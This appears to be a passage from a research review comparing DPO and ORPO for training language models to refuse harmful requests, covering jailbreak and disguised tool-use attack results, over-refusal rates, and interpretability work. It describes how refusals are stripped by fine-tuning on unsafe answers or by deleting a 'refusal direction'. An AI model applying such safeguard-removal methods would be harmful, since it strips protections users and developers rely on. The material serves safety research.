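Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used preference training to make a model safer. They started with LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model without safety training, and used SFT to teach it to follow instructions. They then trained copies of the resulting model on about 20,500 examples. Roughly half came from PKU-SafeRLHF, from which they took only pairs with one answer marked safe and the other unsafe.

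The comparison also included PPO and KTO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model against a separate reward model. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers.

The table gives safety scores from 0 to 1. PKU-SafeRLHF is the familiar test because the training data came from the same source. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are unfamiliar. "Fall" is the drop from the score on the familiar test, so a negative number means the score rose.

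| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Fall | DataAdvisor | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 0.874 | 0.603 | 0.271 | 0.386 | 0.488 |
| ORPO | 0.940 | 0.731 | 0.209 | 0.665 | 0.275 |
| KTO | 0.963 | 0.785 | 0.177 | 0.753 | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.949 | 0.857 | 0.092 | 0.995 | −0.046 |
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.905 | 0.077 | 0.982 | 0.000 |

On familiar questions, all four methods did well and ORPO was only 0.042 behind DPO. On DataAdvisor the gap grew to 0.317, and the model trained with ORPO gave harmful answers to 50.1% of the questions, compared with 2.6% for DPO and 0.4% for PPO. ORPO still improved on the starting model, which gave harmful answers to 91.4%.

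At the low sampling temperature used for these scores, every method refused fewer than 3% of harmless prompts, so DPO's result did not come from refusing everything. However, those prompts were ordinary instructions, which are less likely to expose over-refusal than harmless prompts that look dangerous. DPO's answers were also longer, and when it refused, it more often added a warning or a safe alternative.

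The language model that judged the answers agreed with human raters on 98.4% of safety verdicts, so its errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps. The training settings could explain part of them. All four methods used five passes through the data, but ORPO had a learning rate eight times DPO's and a preference-term weight of 0.5, ten times the weight Vennemeyer and colleagues used. PPO is the only method that Janiak and colleagues describe tuning.

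They repeated the experiment with Qwen2, a newer model from Alibaba, but without PPO. The next table gives the percentage of harmful questions that received a harmful answer, with both models sampled at a higher temperature.

| Model and test | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, BeaverTails | 11.0 | 28.6 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, DataAdvisor | 2.4 | 34.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2, BeaverTails | 42.4 | 16.9 | 47.6 |
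| Qwen2, DataAdvisor | 42.1 | 15.8 | 59.8 |

DPO remained ahead of ORPO with Qwen2, but its lead on BeaverTails was about 5 points, down from about 31 with the other model, and KTO was much safer than either. DPO's safety score fell by 0.356 from the familiar questions to BeaverTails, while ORPO's fell by 0.249. Janiak and colleagues call the trade-offs consistent across the two models. The order of DPO and ORPO was consistent, but DPO's strong performance on unfamiliar questions was not.

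### Falcon 11B

An earlier comparison, first released in 2024, found an even larger gap. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) took a version of the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 11B that had gone through SFT on general dialogues and trained it on 47,077 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested it with about 14,000 plainly worded harmful prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

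| Model | Safe answers to plain prompts | Attack success rate, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.42% | 45.60% |
| ORPO | 66.35% | 33.06% |
| DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% |

ORPO barely changed the model's answers to plain prompts, but made them less safe on hate speech and self-harm. Nine other preference methods reached at least 95% on the same test. ORPO was the only one of the eleven methods without a reference model and the only one with an SFT term.

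Alami and colleagues published no learning rates or numbers of training passes, which makes ORPO's failure hard to interpret. A learning rate that is too low also leaves a model almost unchanged, and ORPO may need a higher rate than DPO, as in Janiak and colleagues' settings. If all eleven methods shared a rate that suited DPO, ORPO was at a disadvantage.

The preferred answers may also have limited ORPO's safety gains. Alami and colleagues required them only to be safer than the rejected ones, so they could still be unsafe, and ORPO's SFT term trains a model to imitate them. When Zhang and colleagues used ORPO with safe-rlhf, whose preferred answers have the same weakness, both of their models ended with unsafety scores near 0.4, while Falcon ended with 34% unsafe answers. The tests were different, so the similar figures could be a coincidence.

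Alami and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the score of 99.30% may include needless refusals. The model trained with DPO still answered ordinary prompts, since its instruction-following score fell only from 0.387 to 0.373.

### Safety training in which ORPO did better

Two other studies favour ORPO. In one, *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to extend three models' refusals to languages that the developers' safety training had not covered. They translated 100 English pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into six languages, which gave 700 pairs including the originals. The table shows average attack success rates in percent for two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. MultiJail and AdvBench-X are sets of harmful prompts in several languages, and CSRT mixes languages within a single prompt.

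| Model and test | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.91 | 22.28 | 14.65 | 11.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-X | 20.86 | 8.31 | 5.40 | 3.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CSRT | 18.10 | 13.65 | 5.71 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 10.95 | 10.11 | 10.64 | 8.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-X | 3.71 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CSRT | 4.76 | 5.74 | 5.71 | 6.67 |

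ORPO was safer than DPO in five of the six comparisons, though never by more than 3.2 points. (MPO, the paper's new method, beat both in all six.) About five-sixths of ORPO's lead for Llama 3.1 on MultiJail comes from Swahili, where ORPO's rate was 21.3% and DPO's was 37.1%. DPO did better in English, with a rate of 6.4% compared with ORPO's 9.5%.

The scoring may have contributed to the difference in Swahili. Zhao, Hu and colleagues counted any response other than a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, including incoherent or irrelevant answers. DPO had damaged the quality of refusals in the Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, and might have had a similar effect in Swahili. ORPO's SFT term trains the model to write the chosen refusals, which could help prevent this. SFT alone was not enough, though, because it left the attack success rate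 for Swahili on MultiJail slightly higher than before training.

The other study, *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), used preference data from annotators in different cultures to make small models less likely to produce stereotypes and insults. With a four-billion-parameter Phi model and questions about Arabic culture, attacks succeeded on 23 of 74 questions (31.08%) after DPO and 3 (4.05%) after ORPO. A safe answer to such a question can correct a stereotype instead of refusing, so the result may be weak evidence about refusals. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, reports lower attack success rates for ORPO across all topics, but it describes the same experiments, so it is not independent evidence.

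*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of models' internal circuits, also found ORPO safer than SFT on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but that comparison does not show how ORPO ranks against DPO.

### Refusing disguised requests to use tools

A model that reliably refuses openly harmful questions may still comply with a harmful request that sounds innocent. In *MCP Safety Training*, John Halloran tested this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools such as a file system. He started with a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and kept 1,150 attacks that a model could carry out with file tools. He then had a language model rewrite each one as a friendly request without suspicious words.

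He used DPO to train eight model versions with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. For an attack, the chosen answer was a fixed refusal and the rejected answer was the sequence of tool commands that would carry out the attack. For a harmless request, the chosen answer used the right tool and the rejected answer used an opposite one, such as a tool that writes to a file instead of reading it.

Halloran sampled ten answers to each of 115 test attacks and counted an attack as strictly refused only if all ten answers were refusals. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest strict refusal rate both before DPO, at 23.8%, and after it, at 34%.

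A model with a strict rate of 34% may still refuse most of the time. If a model refused each attempt at an attack with a probability of 0.9, it would refuse ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Averaged over the models trained with DPO, the share of answers that were refusals was nearly four times the strict rate. The strict rate is still a sensible measure for this kind of attack, because one successful attempt can give an attacker access to a computer.

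The results depended heavily on the starting model. DPO worked especially poorly on models trained for reasoning, either with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO or on the answers of GRPO-trained models. For one of these, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the training loss soon levelled off, and training for several times as long only doubled its very low strict refusal rate. DPO failed similarly in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, where good training figures did not lead to refusals either.

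Halloran got better results by using the same data without training on it. For each request, he retrieved similar harmless requests and attacks from the training set and added them to the prompt. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusal rate to 73.4%, or to 79.8% when combined with DPO. The data therefore contained enough information to recognise most of the attacks, but DPO had not taught the model to use it reliably.

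The learning rate may be one reason for the low rates. Halloran took his learning rate from an earlier DPO recipe, and it was a fortieth of the one Vennemeyer and colleagues used for their adapters. He also tried nine other losses related to DPO, not including ORPO, on a smaller Llama model, and standard DPO worked best. The models still accepted nearly all the harmless requests in the test, so caution about over-refusal does not explain the low rates.

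### Where the studies disagree

The table lists the main comparisons by what the researchers started with, how they trained the models and what they tested.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Test | Safer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Safety-aligned models | Ordinary tasks, up to 800,000 tokens | Harmful requests in simple jailbreaks | ORPO after long training |
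| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B and Qwen2 after SFT | About 20,500 examples, five passes | Harmful questions, familiar and unfamiliar | DPO, by less with Qwen2 |
| Alami and colleagues | Falcon 11B after general SFT | 47,077 safety pairs | Plain and adversarial prompts | DPO, by a wide margin |
| Zhao, Hu and colleagues | Safety-aligned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 700 safety pairs in seven languages | Harmful prompts in several languages | ORPO, narrowly |
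| Banerjee and colleagues | Small chat models | Preferences about cultural sensitivity | Offensive questions about cultures | ORPO |
| *MCP Safety Training* | Eight versions of open models | 4,410 pairs about tool use | Disguised attacks, ten answers each | DPO only |

The result for ordinary tasks is consistent with the results for LLaMA-7B and Falcon. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how much safety a model loses while it learns something else, whereas the other two studies measured how much safety it gains from training on safety data. A method that changes a model only slightly would lose little safety in the first case and gain little in the second. ORPO's low accuracy in mathematics and its weak effect on Falcon are both consistent with such small changes. However, ORPO does not always change models so little. When Zhang and colleagues used the two methods to remove refusals, ORPO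 changed models far more than DPO did.

Falcon's score of 99.30% after DPO is also compatible with Llama 3.1's 34% on disguised attacks, because the tests were different. Falcon had to give one safe answer to each prompt, and most of the prompts were openly harmful. Llama 3.1 had to refuse each prompt ten times in a row, and the prompts were written to sound harmless.

The studies that trained models on safety pairs disagree about which loss makes a model safer. Alami et al., Janiak et al., and Zhao, Hu et al. all used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, but only Zhao, Hu et al. found that ORPO did. The starting models may explain this. Falcon and LLaMA-7B had to learn to refuse, while the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models used by Zhao, Hu et al. already refused in English and had to learn to do so in other languages. DPO also usually does better at restoring removed refusals, which fits this explanation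 because most of the models in those experiments no longer refused reliably either. But the three studies also used different amounts of data, from 700 to 47,077 pairs, and none reports tuning hyperparameters for both losses.

The results for Gemma 2 conflict most directly. Zhao, Hu and colleagues used ORPO to train the original model on 700 pairs, and it became slightly safer on two tests out of three. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that was just as safe as the original on 950 pairs from safe-rlhf, and its unsafety score rose from 0.02 to 0.42. The chosen answers probably explain most of this difference, because Zhao, Hu and colleagues describe theirs as safe, while those in safe-rlhf were mixed. Training Gemma 2 with each loss on each set of pairs, and giving all four models the same test, would check this explanation.

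Like Zhang and colleagues' study, these comparisons of DPO with ORPO did not include DPO with an added SFT term, which *How I Aligned Your Model* used with a weight of 0.2. They therefore can't separate the effect of ORPO's SFT term from the effect of having no reference model.

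## Explanations for the difference, and measurements inside the models

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and ORPO to the training data. In their removal data, every chosen answer contains specific harmful content, and the rejected answers are all similarly worded refusals. In the restoration data, the answers vary widely, and the chosen answer only has to be less harmful than the rejected one.

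Ordinary LoRA training removed refusals from three of the four models, so the researchers infer that imitating unsafe answers token by token works well for this purpose. ORPO trains this imitation through its SFT term and also makes refusals less likely through its odds-ratio term. DPO makes refusals less likely too, but has no term that trains the model to write the unsafe answer, so the model may stop refusing without starting to comply. The researchers argue that imitation is a disadvantage when restoring refusals, because SFT and ORPO teach the surface wording of the safer answers, whereas DPO teaches which of two answers is less harmful, and this carries over better to new questions.

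The refusals in the removal data hardly vary, but both methods train against them, so their uniform wording doesn't by itself favour ORPO, and the argument has a gap. ORPO's SFT term imitates the unsafe answers, which differ from question to question. Zhang and colleagues also did not check whether ORPO had learned only surface wording during restoration, although its weak safety on unfamiliar questions in Janiak and colleagues' study would fit that idea.

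### Reading Gemma 2 layer by layer

To support their account of removal, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, a way of reading a model's intermediate layers as words. Gemma-2-9B passes a prompt through 42 layers, each of which updates the hidden embedding. Normally the model converts only the last layer's output into token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier:

$$\text{scores}^{(l)} = W^\top\,\text{norm}\big(h^{(l)}\big),$$

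where $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden embedding after layer $l$, $W$ contains the unembedding vectors and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The top tokens are roughly what the model would write next if it skipped its remaining layers.

Zhang and colleagues asked the original Gemma 2 and the altered versions one question about violence. The table shows what they observed alongside each version's unsafety score on the full test.

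| Version of Gemma 2 | Unsafety score | Words decoded in the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.022 | Apologies, from layer 27 to layer 42 |
| After LoRA | 0.089 | Much the same apologies |
| After DPO | 0.226 | Hesitation, with words such as "not" and "sure" |
| After ORPO | 0.796 | Harmful content from about layer 30 |

Their evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that DPO had only suppressed the refusal, while ORPO had overwritten the mechanism behind it. They analysed a single prompt, and the decoded words add little to the scores, since a model about to write a harmful answer must favour harmful words by its last layers. Even the hesitation after DPO is ambiguous, because "sure" is also a common way to begin a compliant answer.

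Decoded words also do not establish cause. Researchers could test whether the layers around 30 matter by copying their activations from the ORPO version into the original model and checking whether it starts to comply. They could test whether ORPO overwrote the refusal mechanism by strengthening the original refusal signal inside the ORPO version. If refusals returned, the mechanism would still be there. They could also compare the ORPO version with the Gemma 2 version trained with full-parameter SFT, which scored 0.513. If harmful content appeared at the same depth there, the pattern would be a sign of successful refusal removal in general, not of ORPO in particular.

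### Earlier studies of what DPO changes

Earlier research on the internals of DPO-trained models began with toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) concluded that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by changing the weights of earlier layers so that a small group of "toxic neurons" becomes less active. These neurons are in the model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the blocks that process each token position separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden embedding, in proportion to its activation.

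*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later tested this account and found it incomplete. The researchers picked the 256 neurons whose vectors best matched a toxicity detector, then set only these neurons in each original model to the activity they had after DPO. This reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect was evidently spread over other parts of the network.

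In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied SFT, DPO and unlearning as ways of making models safe. According to a summary in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, they attributed the failures of all three to how little the training changes the MLP weights. That would help explain why refusals are easy to remove, but it would not explain a difference between DPO and SFT.

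### Refusal as a direction

Much of the later work describes refusal as a direction in the space of hidden embeddings. Researchers run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the embeddings for each group at a given layer and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Removing the part of every embedding that lies along $r$ often makes a model comply with harmful requests while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. This technique deletes the model's "internal refusal signal" without fine-tuning.

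*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO itself as approximately shifting the embeddings along one fixed direction. The argument starts from the difference between two token vectors, as in the earlier case of one-token answers. The paper notes that the argument is exact only where two answers first diverge, and that different pairs of answers may have different directions.

The refusals in removal data begin so similarly that the pairs may come close to sharing one rejected answer. If the unsafe answers begin in many different ways, the pushes away from the usual refusal opening add up over the dataset, while the pushes towards the unsafe openings partly cancel. DPO would then weaken refusals more than it taught compliance, which would fit the hesitation in Gemma 2. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

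Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, did measure how the wording of refusals shapes the direction, using OLMo 2 with one billion parameters. The study relies on the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It indicates roughly how many directions the matrix spreads over. For a matrix that records the first token of each refusal in a dataset, the stable rank is simply

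$$\frac{1}{\text{share of refusals that begin with the most common token}}.$$

If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25. With 16 equally common openings it is 16.

In the finished model, the embeddings behind refusals had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 over 60 prompts. Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank, and deleting the refusal direction then removed fewer refusals. Uniform refusals therefore seem to make a model's safeguard more fragile, at least against this attack. The experiment used one small model, harmless questions and SFT, so it doesn't show whether varied openings would also protect against DPO or ORPO.

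Labunets also compared the versions of OLMo 2 that its developers released after each stage of training. The refusal direction was already present after SFT and barely changed during DPO or the reinforcement learning that followed. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found much the same geometry in a small Llama model whether it was safety-trained with DPO or with the study's other method. Neither result suggests that DPO produces a distinctive kind of refusal.

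### Circuits after SFT and ORPO

No comparable study has measured DPO and ORPO side by side, but Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared ORPO with two kinds of SFT in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained all the weights of three copies each of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: one with ordinary SFT, one with SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and one with ORPO.

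The table gives percentages. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT measure attack success, mostly with disguised requests, and the last column gives over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
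| Gemma 2 | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, though for Qwen3 on StrongREJECT its lead over SFT with reasoning was negligible. An appendix states that SFT with reasoning gave the largest reduction, which contradicts these figures. ORPO also over-refused less than ordinary SFT on every model.

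Nguyen and colleagues did not quite hold the training data fixed, although they say they did. The SFT models trained on 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety examples. ORPO requires preference pairs, so they built 11,179 from the safety prompts, apparently without including the harmless instructions. If so, the ORPO models saw nearly three times as many safety examples, which could account for much of their lead. The difference in data could also explain why the ORPO models did worse on a knowledge test. The test had 200 questions with four options each, and the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

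Reasoning changed the refusal direction inside the models more than preference training did. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers (1 means the same direction).

To find which parts of a model cause refusals, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced the activation of one layer or component with its value from a harmless prompt. They then measured the change in $L$, the gap between the scores of the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token:

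$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

Suppose $L$ is 6 for the harmful prompt and −2 for the harmless one. If replacing one component lowers the 6 to 2, then $\Delta$ is 0.5, so that component accounts for half the difference. A negative $\Delta$ means the component works against refusal.

ORPO had no consistent effect across models on which components influenced refusal. In Llama 3.1, the largest effect after SFT came from one attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. This head worked against refusal, with a value of −0.33. After ORPO, its effect was −0.15, and the influence on refusals was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma 2, the influence was spread fairly evenly after both SFT and ORPO, with values from 0.24 to 0.47, but the rankings of components were unstable when the researchers resampled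 the prompts. In Qwen3, MLPs had the most influence regardless of the training method.

The Gemma 2 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ORPO restructures the model's processing in a way that SFT does not. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 44.2% after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO, yet the two models' directions and circuits looked alike. These measurements evidently don't capture what made the ORPO model so much safer. They also come from models learning to refuse, and a model losing its refusals may change differently.

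### Steering and the proposed trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the trained models by steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the embeddings while the model runs. The effects of steering depended heavily on the model. In Llama 3.1, moderate steering reduced accuracy on the knowledge test to 0% after SFT or ORPO and to 4% after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma 2, accuracy hardly changed. Steering the Gemma 2 ORPO model away from refusal cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised attack success only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

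The effect of steering also depended on where it was applied. After SFT with reasoning, steering Gemma 2 towards refusal at the layers with the largest refusal direction lowered attack success from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers where patching had the largest effect lowered it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Steering a single attention head worked poorly in every case. It slightly increased over-refusal in the Gemma 2 ORPO model and made the Llama SFT model repeat one token over and over.

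Based on these results, the paper proposes a three-way trade-off between making refusal depend on many components, making safety adjustable without a loss of ability, and making errors correctable with small local edits. None of the training methods tested achieved all three, but results from nine trained models can't establish that one goal must come at the expense of another. The paper also criticises ORPO's separation of safety from ability, citing Gemma 2's over-refusal. However, the steered Gemma 2 model kept its score on the knowledge test, which is how the paper had defined separation.

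### The SFT term as the cause

If ORPO's SFT term causes the difference, DPO's lack of one could explain its results in both removing and restoring refusals. As in the three-answer example, DPO could replace the rejected answer with evasion, which would make it look weak at removal and strong at restoration. The hesitant words in Gemma 2 support this explanation, as does Razin and colleagues' finding that the probability of chosen refusals rose with an SFT term but fell sharply without one.

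DPO's fading gradient could add to the effect. It can weaken before the model is likely to write a whole harmful answer, whereas the SFT loss keeps raising each token's probability until it is close to 1.

The results for Gemma 2 are the main evidence against this account. LoRA fine-tuning with only the SFT loss left the model less unsafe than DPO did without any SFT term. Yoon and colleagues also found that DPO could suppress refusals in open-weight and proprietary models, so a method does not need an SFT term to remove them.

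Outside safety, the SFT term can even hinder training. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions and tuned each method. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model, corrected for length.

| Training | Win rate |
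|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% |
| ORPO, from the pretrained model | 14.8% |
| ORPO, after a separate SFT stage | 13.4% |
| Odds-ratio term alone, after a separate SFT stage | 24.1% |
| DPO, after a separate SFT stage | 23.4% |

Once they had moved SFT into its own stage, ORPO performed about as well as DPO. They suggest that the SFT term is redundant because the odds-ratio term already contains a likelihood term. Writing $P^+$ and $P^-$ for the length-normalised probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the odds-ratio term equals

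$$-\log P^+ - \log(1-P^-) + \log\big(P^+(1-P^-) + P^-(1-P^+)\big).$$

The first part is the SFT loss averaged over tokens, but the last part can cancel it. In the earlier three-answer example, the shift from refusal to evasion leaves the first part unchanged but lowers the last from −0.12 to −2.24, so the whole term falls. The odds-ratio term alone therefore does not force the model to comply, and the explicit SFT term could matter more for removing refusals than it did for following instructions.

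Researchers could directly test whether the SFT term explains the difference by adding one to DPO and removing it from ORPO, using Zhang and colleagues' preference pairs and models. The judges would have to count refusals, evasions and harmful answers separately. If the term is responsible, DPO with it should behave like ORPO, and ORPO without it should produce more evasions.

### The missing reference model

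DPO measures change from a reference model, which during removal is the original model that refuses. This might make refusals harder for DPO to remove. ORPO has no reference model. Alfano and colleagues say its SFT term takes over that role by keeping the model close to the training data, which in removal means the unsafe answers.

DPO's negligible effect on utility during removal is consistent with this account. Gorbatovski and colleagues also observed that when $\beta$ was high, models trained with a reference model stayed close to it, while models trained with the odds ratio still ended some distance from it.

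The restoration results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The reference in those experiments was the altered model, yet with safe-rlhf, DPO changed Llama 3.1's average safety and utility more than any other method. In Alami and colleagues' experiment with Falcon, ORPO was the only method without a reference and changed the model's safety least. Gorbatovski and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either the reference ratio or the odds ratio after tuning. On ArenaHard, another test of instruction-following, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with DPO and 20.9% with ORPO, with margins of error of about two points.

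Researchers could test the effect of the reference model by training once with the standard DPO loss and once with the reference probabilities deleted, keeping everything else the same. If the second run removed refusals much more effectively, that would show that the reference model had limited DPO.

### The format of the training data

The answers that ORPO trains a model to imitate clearly matter. The best support for Zhang and colleagues' own explanation comes from their experiment with swapped labels in the removal data. ORPO restored refusals better with the resulting uniform refusals than with either of the mixed datasets. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ORPO also made Gemma 2 very safe, apparently by training on clearly safe answers, whereas safe-rlhf had left the model with an unsafety score above 0.4.

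The other half of the explanation, that varied and merely comparative data suit DPO, has less support. DPO restored refusals less well with hh-rlhf than with safe-rlhf, although both datasets are varied and comparative. In Kim and colleagues' work on SafeDPO and Zhao and colleagues' work on DOOR, DPO also made models safer with pairs that clearly contrast a safe answer with a harmful one. Mixed answers may simply harm DPO less than ORPO, because DPO doesn't train the model to imitate them.

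The experiments so far don't separate the effect of data format from the effect of training direction. Zhang and colleagues always removed refusals with sharply contrasting pairs and mostly restored them with mixed ones. They tried the swapped labels only with ORPO, so the most important missing experiment is to run DPO on the same swapped pairs. If ORPO restored refusals at least as well as DPO in that comparison, format would explain the reversal. If DPO still restored them better, the cause would more likely be the difference between teaching a model to refuse and teaching it to comply. The complementary test would remove refusals with varied pairs in which the chosen answer is only somewhat more harmful.

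### Too little tuning

DPO may also have done badly at removing refusals because the default settings did not suit it. Results on instruction-following make this plausible. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method, many of the advantages that earlier papers had reported disappeared. ORPO's original loss has no $\beta$, and adding one to the odds-ratio term raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate by 3.5 points. Yoon and colleagues' success in suppressing refusals with DPO also supports this explanation.

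The settings were, however, strong enough to change a model. With the same learning rate and number of passes, DPO made several altered versions of Llama 3.1 much safer, even with the hh-rlhf dataset, which had only 28% more pairs than the removal data. If poor tuning explains why DPO was weak at removing refusals, the same settings must suit restoring them much better. That is possible, because refusals are shorter and more predictable than detailed harmful answers.

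To settle the question, researchers would have to search over the learning rate, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ separately for each method and each direction, with the same number of trials and several random seeds. They would have to choose the settings on one set of questions, report results on another, and compare only models that had lost similar amounts of utility. If the gap disappeared under these conditions, the default settings would have caused it, but if it remained, the cause would have to be the losses themselves or their interaction with the data.
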